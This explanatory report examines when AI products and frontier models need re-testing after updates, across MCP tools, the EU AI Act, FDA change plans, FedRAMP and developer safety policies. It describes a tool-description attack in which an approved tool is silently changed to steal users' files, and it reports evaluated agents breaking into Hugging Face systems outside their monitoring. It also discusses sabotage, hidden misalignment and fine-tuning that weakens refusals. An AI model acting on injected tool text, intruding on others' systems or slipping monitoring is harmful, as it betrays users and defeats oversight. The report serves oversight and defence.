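According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, a third malicious version appeared on 21 October 2026, after somebody left a master key in a public repository in May and the project loosened a release check that same week. Tech Trenches recommends pinning a reviewed release.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. Each tool's definition includes its name, the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language. The model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so adding a sentence to it can change what the assistant does.

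*ETDI* (2025) describes how a provider could exploit this by changing a harmless tool after the user has approved it. Client software typically doesn't recheck the tool's full definition before each use, so if the name and version stay the same, it doesn't prompt the user to approve the tool again. In the paper's invented example, a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" keeps its label but starts searching the user's documents for financial terms and uploading the files it finds. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that clients still don't alert users when a definition changes.

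An inventory that lists the tool by name and version would not change. One that included a hash of the tool's definition would change, but only if the provider had altered the definition and not just the code behind it. A capability comparison might miss the wallpaper tool, which plausibly needed access to both files and the network from the start. If only the description changes, there is no new code to analyse, because the model acts on the new text with access it already has.

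The proposed remedy amounts to re-certification. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends the scheme from *ETDI*, in which providers sign each definition under a fixed version number, and any functional change needs a new signature and fresh authorisation. A dishonest provider could still sign a harmful change, but the user would get a second chance to refuse it. Changes to the server's code that don't alter the definition would still be hard to detect from outside.

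### Approved products that gain AI features

When the vendor of the document assistant switches on a new AI feature, the agency has no new file to compare and depends on the vendor to announce the change.

US federal purchasing rules once addressed this. Crowell & Moring's *OMB releases guidance to advance federal AI acquisition* describes M-24-18, a 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies. Under the memorandum, agencies had to require contractors to notify them and get their acceptance before integrating new AI features or components into a product under contract. This requirement is a proper trigger for review because the vendor has to wait for the agency's answer.

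OMB rescinded the memorandum in April 2025 and replaced it with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). According to the National Law Review, the new memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, so older contracts may contain different terms. It excludes AI embedded in common commercial products that have substantial uses other than AI, according to Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025). The document assistant would probably be covered, because AI is its main purpose. An ordinary word processor or records system that gained a summarising feature in an update probably would not be, even if it handled the same letters.

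The memorandum also directs agencies, while vendors are bound by their contracts. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that any AI-specific directive will need changes to the federal acquisition regulations before it binds contractors. Until then, an agency that wants notice of new AI features should require it in each contract, including contracts for products not bought as AI. The clause should require acceptance as well as notice, and name the person who receives the notice.

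### Why the method does not carry over to models

Code has to make a call to reach a file or a network, and a tool can list those calls. A model's weights contain no calls, only numbers that the software running the model uses in long series of multiplications and additions. The arithmetic is much the same whether the model is summarising a letter or writing an attack program. If the agency analysed that software before and after the contractor retrained the adapter, the two reports would be identical, because retraining changes only the numbers in the adapter's matrices. No entry in the file indicates skill at hacking the way a call to open a connection indicates network access. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular concepts, but they have no complete list of a model's skills to compare with last month's.

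Code analysis has a milder form of the same problem. Google warns that a library with exactly the expected capabilities may still do its job wrongly. The report would also miss an improvement, such as a chess program learning to play much better, if it required no new access. Reviewers can accept this for most libraries because malicious code usually needs files, a network or another program to do harm. A model, however, can do harm through its answers alone. If someone asks the agency's summariser for working attack code and gets it, the model has used only the access it needs to summarise a letter.

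The comparison is still useful for the software around the model. When staff connect the assistant to the case database and to outgoing mail, they add two entries to the list of its tools and permissions. How much the assistant could do with that access depends on the model's skill, which the agency has to measure by running the model on difficult tasks.

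## Which changes to an AI product require a new official assessment

Testing a model on difficult tasks takes time and money, so few organisations will do it after every change. Officials who write approval rules have to decide which changes justify retesting. The EU's AI Act uses a legal definition, and the European Commission has added a rule based on computing power for people who modify general-purpose models. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves planned updates to medical devices in advance, while FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies, sorts changes into categories.

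### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rule on modifications covers only high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because their intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, law enforcement and decisions about who can receive public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples to help providers and authorities work out which systems are high-risk.

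An assistant that summarises general correspondence is probably not high-risk. But if the agency pays housing benefit and its caseworkers use the summaries to judge who is eligible, the assistant comes close to a high-risk use on the list. Its vendor might still classify it as not high-risk because it only prepares material for a human decision. That classification matters a lot, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose series on the subject had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. While the classification stands, the rule on substantial modification does not apply, but a market surveillance authority can overturn the vendor's decision.

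Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
3. It affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

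The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The agency could therefore become responsible for assessing an assistant it bought.

For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the new assessment itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists system types for approving outside assessors, and the only Annex III systems it includes are biometric. The assistant's vendor would therefore examine its own product and declare that it complies. It could also reuse some old results, because the European Commission's general guide to EU product rules, as summarised by CERRE, does not require new tests of aspects the change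 doesn't affect.

The requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of them directly limits a system's capabilities. If retraining enabled the adapter to write attack software, a reviewer would have to argue that this ability made the risk assessment wrong or the system less secure. That argument would be reasonable, but someone would first have to discover the ability.

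### Changes that the provider planned

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the change must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Planning can also help providers of systems that do not learn on their own, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change that the provider foresaw.

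This gives providers what CERRE calls a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. If the vendor's documents provide for quarterly retraining on new letters, by a fixed method and with a minimum accuracy, a retrained adapter can go into service without a new assessment. If they provide for "updates to the underlying language models", the vendor might claim that switching to a far more capable hosted model needs no new assessment either. The Act requires a detailed description of planned changes and of the measures that will keep the system compliant, which should rule out such a vague plan, although in the assistant's case the vendor judges its own plan.

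Even a well-planned change to one vendor's AI system can undermine the approval of another vendor's system. CERRE describes a hospital with linked AI systems from different vendors. One system scores each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set the alarm threshold for monitoring the patient afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its model on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. The recalibration is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores that are distributed differently from those its vendor tested it with, so it may perform worse even though it hasn't changed.

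### Application dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the AI Act's preamble, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

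According to the Omnibus's preamble, a provider qualifies for the grace period if it has lawfully sold a single unit before the date. It can then keep selling the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. If the assistant's vendor qualifies this way, a significant change in 2028 would trigger the product's first conformity assessment under the Act, so there would be no earlier assessment to compare the changed system with. The vendor would also have a reason to delay improvements until 2030 or describe them as minor.

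### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The agency's summarising model is a general-purpose model with an adapter on top. The AI Act imposes separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, even if nobody uses the model in a high-risk system. Providers must document the model and, if it is among the most powerful, assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission published guidelines on the scope of these duties to clarify when this happens, shortly before the duties began to apply in August 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

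The guidelines rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission treats this as a sign that the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

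Suppose the contractor fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters (another name for weights) on 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

A third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24, or roughly 80,000 times the contractor's total. If an average letter has 500 tokens, the contractor used 200,000 letters and would need about 16 billion to reach the threshold. Even if the Commission added up every run, a contractor that retrained four times a year would take about 20,000 years to reach it. The lower threshold, a third of 10^23, is about 800 times the contractor's total. The gap is wider with a LoRA adapter, because leaving the original weights unchanged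 reduces the operations needed by about a third.

The rule is easy to apply because the contractor can calculate the compute before training starts, without testing anything. It only determines who must take on a model provider's duties, and frontier developers have separate duties to test their own models. Compute is a poor indicator of whether a small modification adds new capabilities, because it measures the amount of training rather than its effect. A base model that already contains a lot of information about software flaws may need very little further training before it helps people exploit them. Connecting a model to new tools can also add capabilities, but it takes no training compute.

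### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

AI models that read medical scans get worse as scanners and patients change, so their makers need to retrain them. Until recently, updates in the United States and the EU required re-approval, a slow and expensive process that left hospitals using obsolete models (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024, *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*). In July 2023, only seven of the 35 EU assessment bodies on one tracking list offered audits within a year. González and colleagues also cite a finding that manufacturers had reported updating only 2 per cent of FDA-approved AI devices with new data.

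The FDA lets manufacturers get approval for planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, on which it issued final guidance in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan when it first seeks approval for a device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how each will be made and tested, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that fits the description and passes the tests without a new approval. According to González and colleagues, a plan can cover a new type of scanner, retraining, a change of architecture, or an additional group of patients. Changes that alter the device's basic intended use or introduce new risks still require an ordinary review.

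With such a plan, the manufacturer tests every update it releases, even those it expects to be trivial, so the main concern is the quality of the tests. González and colleagues complain that neither the FDA nor the AI Act specifies what counts as better or worse performance. They want manufacturers to decide, before approval, the metrics and their weights, the statistical tests for a significant difference, and what to do when an update helps some patients and harms others.

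The agency could apply the idea to its adapter. For example, the plan could allow quarterly retraining on new letters, using the same base model and method, as long as the adapter made serious errors in no more than 10 of 500 test letters. An adapter that exceeded this limit would stay out of service. The plan would also need a separate test for skill at writing attack software, because an adapter could gain that skill and still pass the letter test.

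### FedRAMP's categories for cloud services

Cloud services change far more often than medical devices, and it would be impractical to approve each change individually. Rules that FedRAMP published in 2025 sort changes into four categories:

- A routine recurring change is part of normal operations, such as an ordinary security patch. The provider does not have to give special notice.
- An adaptive change takes some planning by engineers but requires little adjustment from customers. The provider notifies customers after making it.
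- A transformative change introduces a major feature or alters how customers use the service. The provider notifies customers beforehand, and again afterwards.
- A change of impact categorisation moves the whole service to a different security level. This requires a new assessment.

In FedRAMP's examples, adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it doesn't expose federal data to a new service. Adding an AI capability that handles federal data in a new way, such as by training on it, is a transformative change.

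These categories suit a security programme, whose main concerns include where data goes and who can reach it, but they are less useful for tracking a model's skill. Judging by the examples, a provider could add a much more capable model to an approved service and tell customers afterwards. Advance notice of a transformative change helps an approver more, because it leaves time to test the new feature before staff use it.

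### The agency's five events

The table applies each test to the agency's five events. It assumes that the assistant is high-risk under the AI Act, that the vendor has an FDA-style plan covering library patches and retraining, and that FedRAMP's categories apply to the whole assistant.

| Event | Substantial modification (EU) | One-third compute rule (EU) | FDA-style change plan | FedRAMP category |
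|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library update | Probably not | No, because nobody trains a model | No new approval if it passes the planned tests | Routine recurring |
| Retrained adapter | Depends on the first assessment and on the effects | No, about 80,000 times too small in the example | No new approval if it passes the planned tests | Probably adaptive |
| Silent change to the hosted model | Possible, but the vendor may not know of it | No, because the provider changed its own model | Outside the plan | Probably adaptive, if the vendor knows of it |
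| New AI feature | Likely if it adds risks or a new purpose | No, unless it involves very large-scale training | Outside the plan | Transformative if it handles data in a new way |
| Connection to the case database and outgoing mail | Likely, and the agency may become the provider | No, because nobody trains a model | Outside the plan | Unclear, because the customer made the change |

Lawyers could argue about several of the EU answers. CERRE discusses a case similar to the adapter example, in which a retailer's HR department periodically retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the system's performance may shift between demographic groups. In another variant, the department lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, which can change the risks without new code or training data. CERRE leaves both cases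 open. In June 2026 it was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification, and suggested that they list changes that do and don't qualify, as EU guidance on medical devices already does.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a compliance checklist, developed with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for recruitment systems that use another company's model. The company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance but depends on the model's provider for much of the technical information it needs. The assistant's vendor is in the same position with its hosted model. If nobody tells the vendor about a silent update, it cannot judge whether the update was substantial.

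The Omnibus gives the vendor some leverage over its suppliers by making breaches of Article 25(4) of the AI Act punishable by fines. That article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs. A vendor could use the agreement to demand notice of model changes, but it would have to specify which changes, because a promise to report "new versions" would not cover a modified classifier that kept its old name.

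Connecting the assistant to outgoing mail is the clearest candidate for a new assessment. CERRE includes external tools among the changes that can affect compliance, and the assistant's purpose arguably changes too if it can send letters as well as draft them. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider of AI agents should start by listing each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the agency, that list would include sending mail. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An agent that stores memories of earlier tasks could drift like this without an update, so no particular event would trigger a review.

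### Deciding whether to re-test without a test

The EU definition is circular in practice. A provider must reassess a system after an unplanned change if the change affected compliance. But the provider often cannot tell whether it did without testing the changed system against the Act's requirements, which is what a conformity assessment does.

Recital 128 in the Act's preamble, which Ferrario also quotes, is broader than the definition. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. This avoids the circularity, because a provider can recognise a possible effect before measuring it. But almost any retraining may affect accuracy, so a strict reading would bring back the delays that González and colleagues describe. The preamble also cannot override the definition, and a provider that wants to avoid an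 assessment will cite the narrower wording.

CERRE proposes a middle ground in which regulators could name conceptual signs of a substantial modification, such as a new function that creates new risks, and support them with performance thresholds where feasible. They could also sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, or the arrangements for human oversight. A vendor can sort a change this way without running a test, but has to measure performance to apply a threshold. If the threshold were a two-point fall in accuracy for any group of applicants, the vendor would need enough test letters from each group to detect such a fall.

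The most promising approach is to run a smaller test after every change to the model and do the full assessment only when the result is worrying. An FDA-style plan works much like this. The vendor would need to choose the test in advance, because after seeing the update it could pick one that the update passes. This approach could still miss a silent change to the hosted model.

Monitoring during use can also supply evidence, and the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do it. Monitoring could show that the new summaries omit more deadlines, but by then the changed system is already handling real cases. It also shows little about skills the system doesn't use on ordinary letters.

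### Whether the updated system is the same system

Some of the difficulty comes from the idea that a substantial modification creates a "new" system. Ferrario argues that the Act contains an implicit theory of what makes a system the same over time. The conformity assessment sets a baseline, monitoring checks whether the system still matches it, and a substantial modification legally ends the old system. The Act thus specifies when a system has become a new one, but not all the conditions for remaining the same one.

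His own standard fills that gap, but read strictly, it requires a system to keep the same level of performance to remain the same system. If retraining halved the adapter's error rate, the assistant would, oddly, be a new system unless the provider had planned for the improvement. Under the Act, a system that makes fewer errors may still comply. The Act's answer seems more sensible for deciding when to reassess, because under his standard providers would have to pay for a new assessment each time they fixed something.

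Ferrario is more persuasive about copies that exist at the same time. In his example, an airport authority buys two border-control systems from one vendor. Both use the same open-source models to recognise faces and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. The authority considers them the same system for its purposes, while the vendor insists that they are different products. The Act has no rule for deciding whether two stand-alone high-risk systems are the same.

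Whether two assistants count as one system affects safety as well as price. Suppose another agency uses the same document assistant with an adapter trained on its own letters, and discovers that the assistant invents eligibility rules. If the two assistants are one system, the vendor should presumably correct both. If they are different systems, evidence about one, including favourable test results, may not apply to the other. A practical answer is to tie evidence to the components that produced it. A fault in the shared base model would then concern both agencies, while a fault in one adapter might concern only its owner. Identifying the faulty component could take some work.

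### Changes that users should hear about anyway

Some changes are too small to require a new assessment but still matter to the people who use the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases where expert users cannot explain why an updated model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Users learn from experience when to trust a system and where it tends to fail. An update may make that experience less reliable, even if the provider has broken no rule.

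Suppose the January adapter left deadlines out of 1 per cent of its summaries, and the approval allowed up to 3 per cent. After retraining, the figure rises to 2 per cent, which is still within the limit, so nobody has to reassess the assistant. But caseworkers who have learned to rely on the summaries will miss twice as many deadlines unless they go back to checking the letters.

Telling users about every update would not solve this. Ferrario and Hatherley note that people overloaded with notices can miss the important ones, and that a clinician in an emergency has no time to read release notes. They propose thresholds for disclosure, set below the level at which a change breaches the system's requirements. A small change would stay in the technical log, a larger one would prompt a notice to affected users, and a breach would go to whoever can stop or reassess the system. For the agency,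 a half-percentage-point increase in missing deadlines might justify a message to caseworkers, while a new interface typeface would not.

The proposal is conceptual and illustrated with a medical example. Different users will need different thresholds: a caseworker needs to know about missing deadlines, while the official who signed the approval may care more about a change of base model. Before either can receive a useful notice, somebody has to test the old and new versions on the same letters. The agency can do that for the adapter if it keeps the January file. For the hosted model, it must have saved the January outputs, because the provider may no longer offer the version that produced them.

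## When frontier developers must test their own models again

The agency could run its 500 test letters through a new adapter in a day or two. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, which can take specialists several weeks. The model keeps changing in the meantime, so each company needs a rule for when its last tests no longer suffice. These rules use four kinds of trigger: growth in training compute, elapsed time, a jump in the score on a quicker test, and a new release or deployment.

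### Compute and the calendar

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. From October 2024, the policy called for a comprehensive assessment whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold or six months of improvements from fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. A developer that doubles its compute and gets twice as much out of each operation has raised effective compute fourfold.

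The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes an example in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, effective compute would take about seven and a half months to grow fourfold, so a developer would reach the six-month limit first.

Testers also had to leave a sixfold buffer under the first version of the policy. A model that passed was supposed to need about six times as much effective compute before it became dangerous, so testing again at four times left some room for error. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not yet good enough to predict its size confidently. Without the buffer, there is no obvious reason to test again at four times rather than two or ten.

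A compute trigger is convenient because developers can plan for it before training begins. It applies to a much larger training run regardless of what the new model is good at. Like the EU's one-third rule, it misses capability gains that need little or no training.

Testing at fixed intervals catches the combined effect of small updates, as well as gains from better ways of using an unchanged model. But a model can improve a lot between tests, and a short interval makes testers hurry. Anthropic's original interval was three months. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that one round of tests finished three days late, and that the extra days improved the elicitation. Some tests in that period still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic extended the interval to six months partly to avoid rushed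 work. That was a reasonable trade-off, since a punctual test that underestimates the model can do more harm than a late one.

### What Anthropic does now

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the fourfold trigger. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any model whose main catastrophic risks it has publicly analysed.

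The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". Anthropic decides what counts, and outsiders can disagree only after they have seen the model. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports for improving transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

The choice of baseline also matters. An analysis in a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model, counts as a public analysis. If Anthropic releases five models in a row, each slightly better than the last and each with such an analysis, the fifth might be far more capable than the first even though no single step was significant. The regular Risk Report should reveal this accumulated change, though it may take a while. A report covers models deployed up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If that date is 1 January and the report appears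 on 31 January, a model released on 2 January might not be covered until the next report on 31 July, almost seven months after its release. Until then, its system card would be the main public evidence.

Fine-tuned variants have no re-testing rule of their own. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and justify each grouping, so a variant could share its parent's analysis unless Anthropic judged it significantly more capable. If Anthropic relaxes a filter described in a Risk Report, it must track and report the change if it is noteworthy, generally in a later Risk Report. An approver who relied on the filter may therefore not learn of the change until months later.

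For internal models, Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, however long staff have already been using the model. Only two kinds of risk count: misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and the automation of research. A large gain in biological knowledge alone would not trigger the requirement, presumably because the people with access are employees. Though limited, the rule fills a gap, because a trigger tied to releases would miss a dangerous model that is only used internally.

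### A cheaper measurement first

Frontier developers can also use a quick test to decide when a slow one is due. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers having to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set level. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants to base these levels on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

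perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a new model that raised the probability to one in seven would lower the perplexity to 7.

Perplexity can be measured without a panel of biologists, and it responds to better data and training methods as well as extra compute. It is much worse at measuring later gains. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that it cannot capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity could also miss gains in a narrow skill. If someone fine-tuned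 a model on working attacks, its predictions of ordinary prose might stay the same or get slightly worse while its hacking improved.

Tests aimed at a particular danger give better early warning. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses automated tests as proxies for dangerous capabilities and follows them with in-depth reviews where needed. For example, on 7 August 2026, after preliminary evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was Critical.

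The full answer took 25 days, but OpenAI added precautions before then. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, including outside training and evaluation. An approver could take the same approach. If a quick test on a new adapter looks bad, the agency can take the adapter out of service while somebody runs the longer test.

### Updates and internal use at OpenAI and Google

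OpenAI's framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The framework would therefore cover some changes that leave the weights alone, which a rule about new models would not. It has the same circularity as the EU's definition of a substantial modification, because OpenAI has to measure an incremental update to learn that the gain was unexpectedly large. Cheap automated tests make that manageable, provided that OpenAI runs them even on updates it expects to change little.

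The framework also covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, praises the framework for including the risks of misalignment during internal deployment, but objects that its sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance OpenAI needs, which leaves little to hold the company to.

Events in July 2026 exposed a weakness in waiting until deployment to test models. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol.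 It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones, and promised to extend the Preparedness Framework across training and deployment. In effect, OpenAI moved some of its checks from release to training.

Google DeepMind's initial schedule was much like Anthropic's. Under its first framework, in May 2024, the company aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By version 3.0 of the framework, in September 2025, it reassessed later versions of a released model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Fine-tuned variants would presumably be reassessed on the same terms. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that version 3.0 also expanded oversight of internal deployments.

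The newest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds it better overall but still dependent on internal judgment, with little external accountability. All three companies now use triggers that track capability more closely than a compute figure did but are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with a decent estimate of training compute could have argued that a developer had passed the fourfold mark, but no outsider can show that a gain was "material" if the developer disagrees.

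### Model reports under the EU code

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter combines all four triggers. During development, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, compute, training stage or access to tools. They complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market and describe it in a Model Report to the EU's AI Office.

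A signatory must update that report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include a material change in capabilities through further training, additional tools or more computing power during use. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed and those about to be superseded.

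These rules are more specific than the companies' own. They account for tools and longer reasoning, which can make the same weights more dangerous, and they set a deadline for deliberate changes. But they still give no numerical threshold for "materially", so a developer that considers an update immaterial can release it first and defend the decision later.

The code lets a signatory do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A full assessment of such a model would probably add little. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company demonstrates that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

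The code defines this term better than most. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios, and its scores on suitable lightweight benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin. The developer must also know of no other difference that would foreseeably raise the risk. The benchmark condition works poorly when scores are close to the maximum. If both models answer 98 per cent of the questions correctly, the new one could still be much better at problems harder than any on the test. The exemption is therefore safest when the new model scores clearly lower than the reference model.

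Customers may not see updates to a Model Report, because the report goes to the AI Office and signatories publish a summary only when needed to reduce risks. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that similarly safe models are exempt from this publication requirement. If the agency wants these updates to trigger its own reviews, it should ask for a contract term requiring its provider to notify it of them.

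### Substantially modified models in California

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The National Law Review explains that the strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

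The Act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. A company can therefore set its own threshold, although it must then comply with its published framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish the transparency report but not a framework, so readers may have no stated criterion to hold them to. The Act also does not prescribe which tests a developer must repeat. A large developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report, but those assessments could be thin.

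Under the Act, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Their frameworks must also cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company (Mayer Brown, 2025).

How much these requirements bind developers depends on what the companies write in their frameworks. OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework that matches its practices to SB 53 and the EU code, and Anthropic has its own compliance framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in the newsletter Zvi, relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's document contains no binding provisions on internal deployments.

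### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, against its AI R&D-4 threshold even though the change in version number was modest. Under the policy then in force, that threshold covered models able to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but acknowledged in the system cards for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

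When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model fell below the threshold meant to catch that risk. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain test result, and an ordinary approver could likewise order a deeper review whenever a result is too close to call.

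Developers also carry over evidence about how earlier models behaved. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its newer models, partly based on experience with earlier ones. That experience is reasonable evidence if the new models were trained similarly and differ only moderately in capability. However, the report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, the record of earlier models would be a poor guide to the new ones.

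## Whether capability gains from fine-tuning are caught

Developers' re-testing rules apply to models the developers change themselves. Customers and publishers also fine-tune models after release, when the developer has finished testing. The agency therefore has to test its contractor's retrained adapter itself, and the right test depends on how the training changed the model.

### Three effects of fine-tuning

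Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill. It can also bring out a skill that earlier tests missed, perhaps because the model rarely succeeded or answered in the wrong format. Finally, it can weaken the model's refusals, so that users can reach a skill it already had. In each case the model helps with something it did not help with before, and users cannot easily tell why.

How far a reviewer should trust the earlier examination depends on the cause. If the fine-tuning taught the model the skill, the January result was correct at the time. If it brought out a skill the model already had, the examiners underestimated the model from the start. If it weakened refusals, the examiners may have known about the skill and relied on a safeguard that no longer works.

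*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes separating teaching from bringing out by measuring how much information the weights absorb. Imagine sending someone the training answers in compressed form, using the model's own predictions to compress them, and training the model on each answer after sending it. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. The measure subtracts the bits that the final model would need for the same answers:

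EDL = Σ −log₂ p(answer, before training on it) − Σ −log₂ p(answer, final model)

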